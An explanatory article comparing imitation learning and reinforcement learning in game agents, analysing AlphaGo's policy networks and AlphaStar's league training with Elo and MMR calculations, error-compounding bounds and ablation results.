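# How much reinforcement learning improves game agents beyond imitation of human play

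## What do imitation and reinforcement learning each teach a game agent?

A game agent, a program that chooses its own actions in a game, can learn from records of human play and from games it plays itself. Researchers have often used both, in that order. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a professional Go player in October 2015, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against earlier copies of itself. DeepMind followed the same order with AlphaStar, for the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI did so with VPT, for the building game Minecraft. Several groups have done the same for NetHack, an old and very hard dungeon game.

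How much stronger did the agents become through their own play? Did that play teach them new abilities, or did it only make them use more reliably what they had learned from people? Researchers now debate the same issue with language models, which learn first from human text and often afterwards from rewards.

### Imitating recorded play

A policy is a function that takes the current situation and gives a probability to each possible action. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, write AlphaGo's policy as p(a|s), the probability of move a in board position s. The program can play by drawing a move at random according to these probabilities, so it would choose a move with probability 0.3 in about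 three of every ten visits to that position.

Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the actions in recorded play. The training procedure takes a recorded situation s, looks up the action a that the human chose there, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that raises the logarithm of that action's probability:

change in weights ∝ gradient of log p(a|s)

Repeated over the whole collection, this maximizes the sum of the log-probabilities of the players' actions. The logarithm heavily penalizes a policy that gives the human's move a low probability. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) uses the same objective for Minecraft, written as a negative log-likelihood to minimize. AlphaGo's cloned policy learned from about 28 million positions and then predicted the human move in 57% of positions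 held back from training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

Suppose that in some position 70% of the recorded players chose move A and 30% chose move B. The policy that gives the recorded moves the highest total log-probability plays A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, even if B wins more games, because the objective doesn't include the result of the game. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that a perfect copy of imperfect demonstrations is still imperfect. Clones can still be strong, because a strong player's typical move is usually good, and Silver and colleagues found that small gains in prediction accuracy brought large gains in playing strength.

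### Why a clone drifts

A second problem would remain even if every recorded player were excellent. The clone learns from situations that the players reached. When it plays, a small mistake may put it in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another. Low prediction error therefore does not guarantee success in play, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) still makes this point about robots.

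An agent trained only by imitation may not learn to recover from mistakes, because the demonstrations can contain few or no examples of recovery. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports two such cases. In a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, an agent trained to imitate a human driver did not fall less often when given more laps of training data, since the laps were nearly all alike and contained little about recovery. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before an obstacle. The agent imitating it sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had never been in that position and so had never shown a way out.

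Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let ε be the chance that the clone departs from the expert's action in a situation the expert would reach, let T be the number of steps in an episode, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

total cost of the clone ≤ total cost of the expert + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the plainest version of the short argument behind the square. The clone makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers from that error, it loses every remaining step. The first error can come at any of T steps, and up to T steps can be lost after it.

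If a clone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step and never recovers, it loses about 4.9 steps on average over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A clone that recovered at once would lose 0.1 and 0.2 steps. Real games can be long, with roughly 150 moves in a game of Go and 72,000 actions in one hour of Minecraft in the VPT experiments.

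The bound describes the worst case, and for very long episodes it is nearly uninformative, since no clone can lose more than all T steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives tighter bounds for some settings. It analyzes cloning with the log-probability objective described above, assuming that the policy network can represent the expert and uses the same weights at every step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the clone's shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. If the expert randomizes and rewards arrive at every step, the shortfall still grows with the square of the length in the worst case. If the total payoff is bounded, as with a single win or loss at the end, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with length. The "expert" in human game records does randomize, because the records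 come from many players who choose differently in the same position. But Go has only one payoff, at the end, so the theory alone doesn't imply that a Go clone must do much worse than the players it imitates.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors can compound exponentially in continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, regardless of the learning procedure. The problem is milder for most game agents, which choose from a discrete list of actions.

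Ross and colleagues improved the clone using only imitation. They let it drive, asked the expert what it would have done in each situation the clone reached, added those answers to the data and trained again. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. This method needs an expert available to answer during training, so old game records aren't enough. Reinforcement learning also trains the agent in the situations it reaches itself, but needs only a score to do so.

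### Learning from wins and losses

AlphaGo's team started reinforcement learning from the clone. They copied the weights of the cloned policy into a second network of identical structure and had it play full games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, a form of self-play. At the end of each game every move received the same number z, which was +1 if the player who made the move had won and −1 if that player had lost. The weights then changed according to a rule known as the policy gradient:

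change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(a|s)

The policy gradient uses the same update rule as cloning, except for the factor z. Cloning makes every recorded human move more likely, while the policy gradient makes every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely.

The rule is crude because a won game usually contains some bad moves, and the update strengthens those too. It works because of averaging. If the agent wins 55% of the games in which it plays a certain move, that move receives +1 in 55 games out of 100 and −1 in the other 45, for an average push of +0.10. A move that leads to a win 45% of the time gets an average push of −0.10. Over enough games this difference outweighs the noise, which is one reason reinforcement learning needs so many games. Silver and colleagues later reduced the noise by subtracting from z the output of a value function, which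 estimates the expected final result from the current position. Winning from an already won position then produces only a small update. They report that this gave a small improvement.

In the earlier position, 70% of players chose A and 30% chose B. Cloning trains the agent to choose them in the same proportions. If the agent wins 45% of its games after A and 55% after B, the policy gradient keeps moving probability from A to B for as long as B wins more often. Silver and colleagues describe this as a shift away from predictive accuracy and "towards the correct goal of winning games". Cloning therefore trains an agent to play as people typically do, while reinforcement learning trains it to collect whatever reward its designers chose. In Minecraft, which has no winner in the ordinary sense, Baker and colleagues rewarded their agent for each item it obtained on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

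The policy gradient can only strengthen actions that the agent tries. With the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, chopping one log in Minecraft takes 60 attack actions in a row. Baker and colleagues put the chance that a naive random policy manages this at one half to the power of 60, or about one in a billion billion. An agent trained to imitate human players already chops trees when reinforcement learning begins, so it earns rewards that reinforcement learning can build on.

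### Forgetting and the KL penalty

Further training can also erase skills the clone already had. The same weights produce the agent's behavior everywhere in the game, so an update made for one situation also alters behavior in others. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) describe the mechanism in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They divide a game into situations close to the start and far from it, such as the first level and the later ones. A clone may be decent at both, but because of its small errors it seldom gets past the first level, so nearly all of its new experience comes from there. While it improves on that level, its skill at the later ones decays, and by the time it can reach them regularly it has to learn them again. Baker and colleagues describe the same danger in Minecraft, where an agent can lose a skill before it reaches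 the point where the skill would earn a reward.

The usual defense is a penalty for moving away from the clone. Researchers keep a frozen copy of the cloned policy and measure how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from it, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the form that Wołczyk and colleagues use, this is the sum over actions of q(a) × log(q(a)/p(a)), where q is the clone and p the new policy. Training subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Suppose the clone splits its choices evenly between two actions. A shift to 60–40 then gives a divergence of 0.02 and a shift to 90–10 gives 0.51, and the divergence grows without limit as either probability approaches zero. The agent can therefore come to prefer one action, but the penalty for abandoning the other is large. Researchers can measure the divergence in the situations that the new policy visits or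 in stored situations from the clone's original training. Using stored situations also protects skills that the agent currently has no occasion to use. But the penalty holds the agent near human habits even where those habits lose games.

### From ratings to win rates

Researchers often state the gain from reinforcement learning in rating points. On the Elo scale, which began in chess, only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player A stands D points above player B, then

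probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For D = 230 the exponent is −230/400 = −0.575, and 10^(−0.575) is 0.266, so the chance of winning is 1/1.266, or 79%. Silver and colleagues give the same figure for a 230-point gap and equate it roughly with one amateur rank in Go. The formula in their methods section uses e instead of 10, which would yield 64%; only base 10 reproduces their 79%. A gap of 100 points corresponds to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. A win probability P corresponds to a gap of D = 400 × log₁₀(P/(1−P)), so an agent that wins 80% of its games against another is about 241 points stronger.

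Elo assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength. If A is rated 230 points above B, and B is 230 above C, the formula predicts that A beats C 93% of the time, even if the two have never played each other. That prediction can be badly wrong when styles counter one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, matches the game's players using its own rating, MMR, which also converts a difference in points into an expected win rate.

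### Sharper or new?

A higher rating shows that an agent wins more often, but not whether it improved through sharpening or through new skills. Sharpening means that the agent more often uses a behavior that the cloned policy already produces within a practical number of attempts. A new skill is a behavior that the cloned policy does not produce within any practical number of attempts.

A Minecraft clone might smelt an iron ingot in one attempt out of 200, and in nine out of ten after reinforcement learning. That large improvement would still be sharpening, because the clone could already smelt iron occasionally. If the clone had failed in all of a million attempts, smelting iron would count as a new skill.

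It is harder to say whether the real clone could smelt iron. Baker and colleagues report that it never completed all the necessary steps when it started in a fresh world. But its training videos included players using furnaces, and the team thought it might have some latent ability to smelt once the many earlier steps were done. If an agent that started from such a clone learned to smelt, this could look like a new skill in a test that begins in a fresh world, but like an improvement to an existing skill in a test that begins at a furnace with ore in hand.

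## How much did reinforcement learning add to AlphaGo's policy network?

AlphaGo's reinforcement-learned (RL) network started as a copy of the cloned network, so the two have the same 13 layers, use the same inputs and take the same time to choose a move. The result of a match between them therefore depends almost entirely on the further training.

### Three weeks of imitation, one day of self-play

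In the cloning stage, Silver and colleagues trained the network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, the upper end of the amateur scale. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, with 340 million steps of 16 positions each. The accuracy usually quoted for the clone, 57.0% of human moves predicted, comes from a larger version that also averaged its answers over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. AlphaGo played with a smaller, faster version that predicted 55.4%.

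The RL stage took one day on 50 processors, about a twentieth of the processor time that cloning needed. It had 10,000 steps, and in each step the current network played 128 games against an opponent from a pool of its own earlier versions, for a total of 1.28 million games. The pool began with the clone, and the team added a copy of the current network every 500 steps. The team varied the opponents to keep the network from learning only how to beat its latest version.

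### More than 80% against the clone

Playing without search, the RL network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to imitate human moves. That win rate corresponds to a gap of at least 241 Elo points, or about one amateur dan. Silver and colleagues do not report the exact percentage or the number of games.

Some changes that involved no reinforcement learning added about half as many Elo points as one day of self-play. A supervised network with 256 pattern detectors per layer won 67% of its games against AlphaGo's own supervised network, which had 192, a gain of 123 points. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a similar gain by giving an earlier network trained on human games the player's rank as an extra input. Setting that input to 9 dan instead of 1 dan raised the same network's win rate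 against a fixed opponent from 49% to 68%, a gain of roughly 135 points.

The way the two networks chose their moves may also account for part of the RL network's advantage. The RL network drew each move at random according to its probabilities. If the clone did the same, it probably lost some games because of the random draws. A policy that puts 2% of its probability on serious blunders in every position would avoid them all only 22% of the time over the 75 or so moves that one player makes in a typical game. It could remove much of that risk by always playing its most probable move, with no further training. Self-play may have had a similar effect by taking probability away from moves that were already unlikely under the clone's policy, which would sharpen existing preferences rather than add a new skill. A match against a clone that always played its top move would show how much of the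 241 points remains, but Silver and colleagues don't report one.

Self-play also prepared the network best for playing against the clone, since every member of the training pool descended from it. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), which interprets game programs in economic terms, points out that a policy trained to beat the clone need not be better against anyone else. The AlphaGo team later had a related problem with ratings. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues included AlphaGo's results against human professionals because its ratings would have been unrealistically high if based only on games against itself.

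### The 85% and the 11% against Pachi

Without any search, the RL network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. Pachi was ranked 2 amateur dan on KGS and simulated 100,000 games before each move.

Silver and colleagues mention alongside this result that the previous best purely supervised network had won 11% against Pachi. That was an earlier network, not AlphaGo's own policy network before reinforcement learning, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure what reinforcement learning added. People still read it that way. *Learning to Play* (2026), for example, gives the 11% as the reason why reinforcement learning was important to AlphaGo.

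But the 11% comes from Maddison and colleagues' 2014 network, not AlphaGo's clone. That network had 12 layers, predicted 55.2% of human moves and always played its most probable move. Maddison and his three coauthors all later worked on AlphaGo, so this was the team's own older network. Silver and colleagues also cite a 12% win rate against Fuego, a slightly weaker program. That result comes from another group, Clark and Storkey at the University of Edinburgh, in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014).

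The win rates of 11% and 85% can't describe a single network before and after one day of self-play. Against the same opponent, they are 664 Elo points apart. That gap implies a win rate of about 98% in a direct match, which nobody would report as "more than 80%".

The extended data of the 2016 paper include a much better baseline, from a tournament among Go programs. The clone, playing without search, won 55% of its games against Pachi, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 62%. So the clone was already about as strong as Pachi before any reinforcement learning. Raising the win rate from 55% to 85% is a gain of 266 Elo points, close to the figure from the direct match.

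The comparison isn't exact, because Pachi was set to 400,000 simulations per move in the tournament, not 100,000. The setting matters a lot, since Maddison and colleagues' network won 47% of its games against Pachi at 10,000 simulations and 11% at 100,000. If the tournament version of Pachi was stronger, as its setting suggests, reinforcement learning added less than 266 points against this opponent. It's hard to say how much less, because the tournament also limited every program to five seconds per move, and Pachi may not always have finished its simulations.

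Either way, more than half of the 664-point gap is between two supervised networks that predict human moves almost equally well. Networks with similar prediction accuracy can therefore differ greatly in playing strength.

### Where the two networks stood among Go programs

In the same tournament, the clone had a rating of 1,517 Elo without search. Pachi had 1,298, and the two strongest commercial programs, Zen and Crazy Stone, had 1,888 and 1,929, with both ranked 6 dan on KGS. Silver and colleagues didn't rate the RL network, but adding the 241 points from the direct match gives an estimate of about 1,760, somewhat below the 6-dan programs.

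The clone had learned from players of 6 to 9 dan. By this rough estimate, it played well below the players it imitated, and self-play closed part of the gap without taking the network past them. That would fit the view that a clone's small errors add up over a long game, but other explanations are possible. The estimate is also loose, because a single rating per program doesn't describe these matchups well. The clone's rating of 1,517 against Pachi's 1,298 predicts that it wins 78% of their games, but it won 55%.

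### Inside the search, the clone did better

AlphaGo did not play its matches with a bare policy network. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position in many simulations. At each point in a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through that move, and u is a bonus:

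u ∝ P / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability that the policy network gives to the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. When a simulation reaches the edge of the explored tree, the program estimates who is winning. Half of the estimate comes from the value network and half from a rollout, a game that a small, fast policy plays to the end. The estimate goes into Q for every move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

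The policy network guides the search toward the more promising moves. When two moves look equally good, the search tries each roughly in proportion to P, the probability the network assigns to it. The search therefore tries a move with probability 0.01 about a tenth as often as an equally promising move with probability 0.10, and may never try it enough to show how good it is.

The clone guided AlphaGo's search better than the RL network that had beaten it. Silver and colleagues attributed this to the variety of human play, because a policy trained on human games spreads its probability across several promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The two networks have the same structure, so speed can't explain the difference. Maddison and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. Their network's ten most probable moves included the expert's move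 in 94% of positions, so a search that starts from such a list seldom misses the move a strong player would make.

This explanation is a guess, which Silver and colleagues qualify with "presumably". They don't say how large the clone's advantage was, or report trying the obvious remedy of adjusting the search's temperature setting, which flattens or sharpens a policy's probabilities before the search uses them. If the RL network's problem was too little variety, flattening its probabilities might have fixed part of it. Flattening would not have helped much if the problem was something else, such as self-play having made the network worse in positions it no longer reached. *Learning to Play* still calls the reversal surprising and says that fully understanding it will take more work.

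According to the tournament ratings, little of AlphaGo's final strength came from the network alone. Every version in the table ran on a single machine with at most five seconds per move.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts, no neural networks | 1,457 |
| Cloned policy network, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with value network only | 1,655 |
| Search with value network and rollouts, no policy network | 2,077 |
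| Search with cloned policy and value network, no rollouts | 2,177 |
| Search with cloned policy and rollouts, no value network | 2,416 |
| Full program | 2,890 |

The full AlphaGo program was rated 1,373 Elo points above the network trained to imitate human moves when that network played on its own. This gap is more than five times the gain that the policy network got from self-play. A larger version of the program, run on many machines, reached an Elo rating of 3,140.

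### What the RL network was for

The RL network contributed to the finished program by playing the games from which the value network learned to predict the winner. It did not choose the program's moves.

The team first tried to train the value network on the human games from KGS. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on positions it had not seen, so it had largely memorized the games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone, and all of the roughly 180 positions in a game share the same result, so the 160,000 games supply only 160,000 results.

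To reduce the memorizing, the team took only one position from each game. It generated more than 30 million games, over 20 times as many as it had used to train the RL network. In each game, the clone played the opening moves up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one move completely at random, to get more varied positions, and the RL network played both sides from there to the end. The training data kept only the position just after the random move and the final result. The error was 0.226 on this data and 0.234 on unseen positions, so the memorizing had almost disappeared.

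The drop in error from 0.37 to 0.234 can't all be credited to reinforcement learning. The first error was measured on human games and the second on self-play games, and one kind may be easier to predict. More importantly, the memorizing stopped because there were so many separate games, and the clone could also have played 30 million games. The RL network's advantage is that it is a stronger player, so the result of a game it finishes is a better indicator of who was ahead. Silver and colleagues found that a value network worked better in AlphaGo when it learned from the RL network's games than from the clone's, though again they give no margin.

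On positions from human expert games, the value network was consistently more accurate than rollouts with the fast policy. A single evaluation was nearly as accurate as rollouts with the RL network and used about 15,000 times less computation. The RL network's clearest practical use was probably to play games in advance for training the value network, because it was far too slow to play out games during a search.

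Adding the value network to a program that already had the clone and rollouts raised its rating by 474 points, from 2,416 to 2,890. Reinforcement learning of the policy network accounts for part of that gain, but the share can't be calculated from the published numbers. Search soon became a better source of training games for the value network than the RL network was. In their later paper, Silver and colleagues explain that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 learned its value network from fast games played by the full program, including search.

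### Stronger at what?

Even among purely supervised networks, the stronger player was not always the better guide for the search. The larger network, with 57.0% accuracy, won 69% of its games against AlphaGo's own supervised network when both played without search, but only 5% when both were used inside the search. It did worse there because it needed 55 milliseconds for each position, against about 5 for AlphaGo's network, so the search could look at far fewer positions.

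A policy's strength depends on how its probabilities are turned into moves. Self-play made AlphaGo's policy network about one dan stronger when it played moves drawn directly from its probabilities, but weaker when a search chose among the moves it suggested.

That second result fits the view that the day of self-play mostly made the network choose more reliably among moves it already had from human games. A search guided by the clone can only make good use of moves to which the clone gives a reasonable probability. If self-play had taught the RL network many strong moves that the clone hardly considered, a search guided by the RL network would probably have played better, but it played worse. This isn't proof, because the RL network may have gained some new moves and lost a larger number of useful old ones, and Silver and colleagues report only the overall effect.

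## How far above its imitation-only agent did AlphaStar climb?

DeepMind trained AlphaStar with reinforcement learning for 44 days on far more hardware than AlphaGo's policy network, which had one day of self-play. It rated AlphaStar before and after this training against people on StarCraft II's public ladder, whereas AlphaGo's trained network played directly against the version it started from.

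StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings, produce armies and try to destroy everything the other has built. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions. Each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units, and sees only the enemy units that come within view of their own units.

### Cloning 971,000 games

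Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained one network per race to predict the actions in 971,000 replays of human games. The players had ratings above 3,500 MMR, which put them in the top 22%. The team then trained the agent further to imitate play from 16,000 games won by players above 6,200 MMR. This raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss against Protoss games. Using only won games slightly resembles reinforcement learning, since the network copies play that worked, but the agent still learned only from human games and never from its own.

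Each network also takes as input a summary of a plan, called z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units that a human player made in a recorded game, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared later. The clone therefore learned to carry out a given plan. In 10% of cases the team set z to zero so that the clone also learned to play without a plan, as the agents later did against people.

A clone's strength has to be measured by its rating against people, because the Elite bot is too weak a test. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement of an earlier version, puts the bot at about gold level, the third lowest of the ladder's seven leagues. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's method on a smaller scale. Their clone beat the same bot in 90% of games but lost some games to players in Platinum, the league just above gold.

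### A league of twelve agents

Self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind's October 2019 post on the finished agent, *AlphaStar*, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that mostly plays rock trains its successor to play paper, the next version switches to scissors, and training returns to rock.

To avoid this, Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents at once, four for each race, all starting from the clone's weights. Each agent learned from wins and losses, as AlphaGo's policy network had. The system periodically froze a copy of each agent and kept it in the league as an opponent. By the end, the league had produced almost 900 frozen players.

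One agent per race was the main agent, which would eventually face people. It played 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against the whole collection of frozen players. The last 15% went to older main agents that it had forgotten how to beat and to past exploiters, which are described below, or to more self-play if there were none. The system chose among frozen players by difficulty:

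chance of meeting player B ∝ (1 − P)^k

Here P is the agent's current win rate against B, and k sets how strongly the choice favors hard opponents. An opponent that the agent always beats gets a weight of 0 and is never chosen. If k = 1 and the agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so it meets them in 7%, 36% and 57% of these games.

Each race also had a main exploiter, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps, the system froze a copy and reset the exploiter to the clone's weights. An exploiter that was losing nearly every game could train against older versions of the main agents closer to its level.

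The remaining two agents per race were league exploiters, which played against all the frozen players in search of strategies that no player in the league could beat. Each time a copy of one was frozen, that exploiter had a one-in-four chance of being reset to the clone's weights. Every agent trained on 32 TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks, so the league used 384.

In a smaller experiment, main agents trained without any exploiters reached 1,540 Elo. Adding main exploiters to the league raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Pure self-play produced a fairly strong agent, at 1,519 Elo, but its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept playing old opponents. Giving the value function information about the opponent's hidden units during training, though not in real matches,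 mattered even more. Without that information, the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents fell from 82% to 22%.

### From 3,699 to about 6,050

The team put three versions of each agent on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service. AlphaStar Supervised was trained only by imitating human play. AlphaStar Mid was then trained in the league for 27 days, and AlphaStar Final for the full 44. All three versions used the same network structure.

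| Race | Supervised (MMR) | Final (MMR) | Gain | Final's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 | 25 wins in 30 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 | 18 wins in 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 | 18 wins in 30 |
| Average | 3,699 | 6,053 | 2,353 | 61 wins in 90 |

AlphaStar Supervised ranked above 84% of human players, AlphaStar Mid above 99.5%, and AlphaStar Final above 99.8%. All three Final agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league.

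Blizzard's model turns a difference of D points into a chance of winning with the normal distribution:

probability of winning = Φ(D / 568)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The 568 is 400 × √(2 + 0.1² + 0.1²), where each 0.1 is Battle.net's minimum uncertainty about a player's rating. For D = 2,353, D/568 is 4.14, and the model predicts that the clone would win about one in 58,000 games against the final agent.

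Nobody has played 58,000 such games. Vinyals and colleagues found that the model fitted actual results well for AlphaStar Final and for players above 6,000 MMR, but matchmaking mostly pairs people of similar strength, so the prediction for a gap this wide is an extrapolation. For comparison, AlphaGo's 80% win rate against its clone corresponds to a gap of 478 MMR points, and AlphaStar's gain is about five times that.

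The clone's final training data came from wins by strong players, and it ended about 2,500 points below the weakest of them. That shortfall is much larger than AlphaGo's, as one would expect if small errors accumulate over thousands of actions. Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap. The final Protoss agent was rated just above 6,200, roughly the lower edge of the group, and the Terran and Zerg agents were somewhat below. Dario Wünsch, a professional player known as TLO and a coauthor of the paper, was rated about 6,335 on the same ladder.

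Eighteen wins in 30 games leave a standard error of about 130 points under the model, and the Protoss rating is no more certain. The Supervised ratings also rest on 30 games per race, starting from new accounts, and may not have settled. AlphaStar Mid's rating was still rising after 50 games, when the team stopped its test because players had worked out which account it was using. The Supervised ratings are Battle.net's running ratings, while the final agent's come from fitting the model above to all 30 results. The team checked the fit on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, against an average of 6,336 from Battle.net. All of these errors are much smaller than the 2,353-point difference.

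The rating also reflects limited conditions. The agents played on the European server, on the four maps Blizzard had kept from an older pool, and only against people who had opted in, although most had. The accounts were anonymous. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, players spent the following weeks trying to work out whether they had met the agent, and some posted replays. Someone who played AlphaStar ten times in a row might have found a weakness to exploit, but Vinyals and colleagues say their test didn't measure that.

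Han and colleagues partially replicated AlphaStar, using one race, one map and a view that didn't depend on a camera. They trained for 57 days, starting from their weaker clone, and the resulting agent beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0 and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. It has no official rating because Tencent had no access to the ladder. Later work on offline reinforcement learning also rated the AlphaStar agents on its own Elo scale.

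### Plain reinforcement learning added little

Throughout the 44 days of training, human data guided the agents' trial and error in two ways. A KL penalty discouraged them from moving away from the cloned policy. The main agents also received extra rewards for following a plan z taken from a human game. These rewards depended on how closely the agent's build order and its list of units and upgrades matched the human ones, and each type was active only a quarter of the time.

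Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data contributed by adding the uses one at a time and comparing the agents' Elo ratings. The win rates those ratings imply depend on the base in the Elo formula. The paper prints e instead of the usual 10, as the AlphaGo paper did, but base 10 fits its results better. The imitation-only agent in this experiment is rated 936 and the Elite bot 603, so base 10 predicts that the agent wins 87% of their games, and base e predicts 70%. Imitation-only Protoss agents won 87% of their games against the bot before extra training on strong players and 96% after it.

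| Training | Elo | Gain over the row above | Expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 149 | | |
| Cloning only | 936 | 787 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone | 1,020 | 84 | 62% |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 | 90% |
| The same, with plans z as well | 1,540 | 140 | 69% |

With e in the formula, the last three win rates would be 55%, 72% and 59%, in the same order of size.

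Plain RL fine-tuning accounted for 84 of the 604 points between the imitation-only agent and the best agent in the table, about a seventh. An 84-point gain means the fine-tuned agent wins 62% of its games against its starting point, a small improvement after billions of steps of training. Adding a KL penalty, which does not reward winning, more than quadrupled the gain. Without human data, the agent was far weaker than the game's "very easy" bot, which is rated 418.

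According to DeepMind's October post, reinforcement learning favors strategies that are easier to improve. The agent then uses the others less, gets worse at them, and so uses them even less. Forgetting of the kind that Wołczyk and colleagues describe may also contribute, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because the penalty protects against both.

Han and colleagues at Tencent saw a similar narrowing when they copied AlphaStar's league, including the KL penalty, with between a thirtieth and a seventieth of the original computing throughput. In several attempts, the penalty didn't stop their main agent from settling within days on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push.

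They also found that holding the agent close to its clone slowed it down, because their clone was weak. AlphaStar could keep its penalty for straying from the clone throughout training because its clone was already good. They added a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the agent from about 12 hours earlier, a reference point that gets better as training goes on. In week-long comparisons, this improved both the main agent and the league as a whole. The benefit AlphaStar got from its penalty therefore depended partly on how good its imitation stage was.

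The human-data experiment was much simpler than AlphaStar's full training run. It used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, no exploiters, and a limit of 10 billion steps, which is a little over two days at the reported training speed. Over the full run's 44 days, plain fine-tuning might have improved further, or it might have settled on an even narrower range of strategies. The test opponents were 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, plus early main agents and exploiters from the full league, and they had all trained on human data. An agent that stays close to human play is probably better prepared for such opponents than one that doesn't, so part of the 380 points may reflect the choice of opponents.

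### Action limits

In the ladder games, AlphaStar Final acted about as fast as its human opponents, averaging 183 to 211 effective actions per minute, depending on the race, against their 165 to 205. Its peaks were much lower. At the 99.9th percentile, the Protoss agent reached 503 a minute and the human players 739. These rates matter because a program can click faster than any person, so reinforcement learning could have mostly taught AlphaStar to use its speed. The agents could execute at most 22 actions in any five seconds. One such action can combine choosing units, giving an order and picking a target, which the game's own counter may record as up to three.

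Vinyals and colleagues also retrained the agent in the same simplified setting with different limits on its rate of action. Halving the limit barely changed the rating, which went from 1,540 Elo to 1,536. At a tenth of the normal rate it fell to 1,145, still 209 points above the clone playing at the full rate, so the gain from reinforcement learning doesn't depend on a high rate of action. Doubling the limit lowered the rating to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. The team guesses that a faster agent spends its training refining its control of individual fights and learns fewer strategies.

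Han and colleagues point out another advantage besides action rate. An agent of this type always selects units and orders them in a single step, where a person needs two. When they built a clone that had to select first, the share of its actions that counted as effective fell from over 80% to about 50%. AlphaStar's imitation-only agent and final agent had the same interface, so the interface alone can't explain the difference between them. But the imitation-only agent copies people, who lack this advantage, while reinforcement learning rewards anything that wins, so some of the 2,353 points could come from learning to exploit the interface. Vinyals and colleagues think their agent mostly didn't, because it stayed close to human habits, and TLO found its control "excellent and precise" but not superhuman.

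The earlier January 2019 version is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning added. It beat both TLO and Grzegorz Komincz, one of the strongest Protoss players, 5–0. But it could see all visible units on the map without moving a camera, had looser action limits, and played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. TLO was also not playing his usual race. Komincz later beat a prototype that had trained for seven days and had to use the camera.

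### New armies and unseen strategies

The mix of units that the main agents built changed over the 44 days, and the exploiters went through different mixes quickly. Strategies had also shifted in the January version's league, where agents first favored risky rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars, then dropped them for slower plans, such as building extra workers to strengthen their economy. Diego Schwimer, a professional player who advised the project, credited the final agent with "strategies and a style that are entirely its own".

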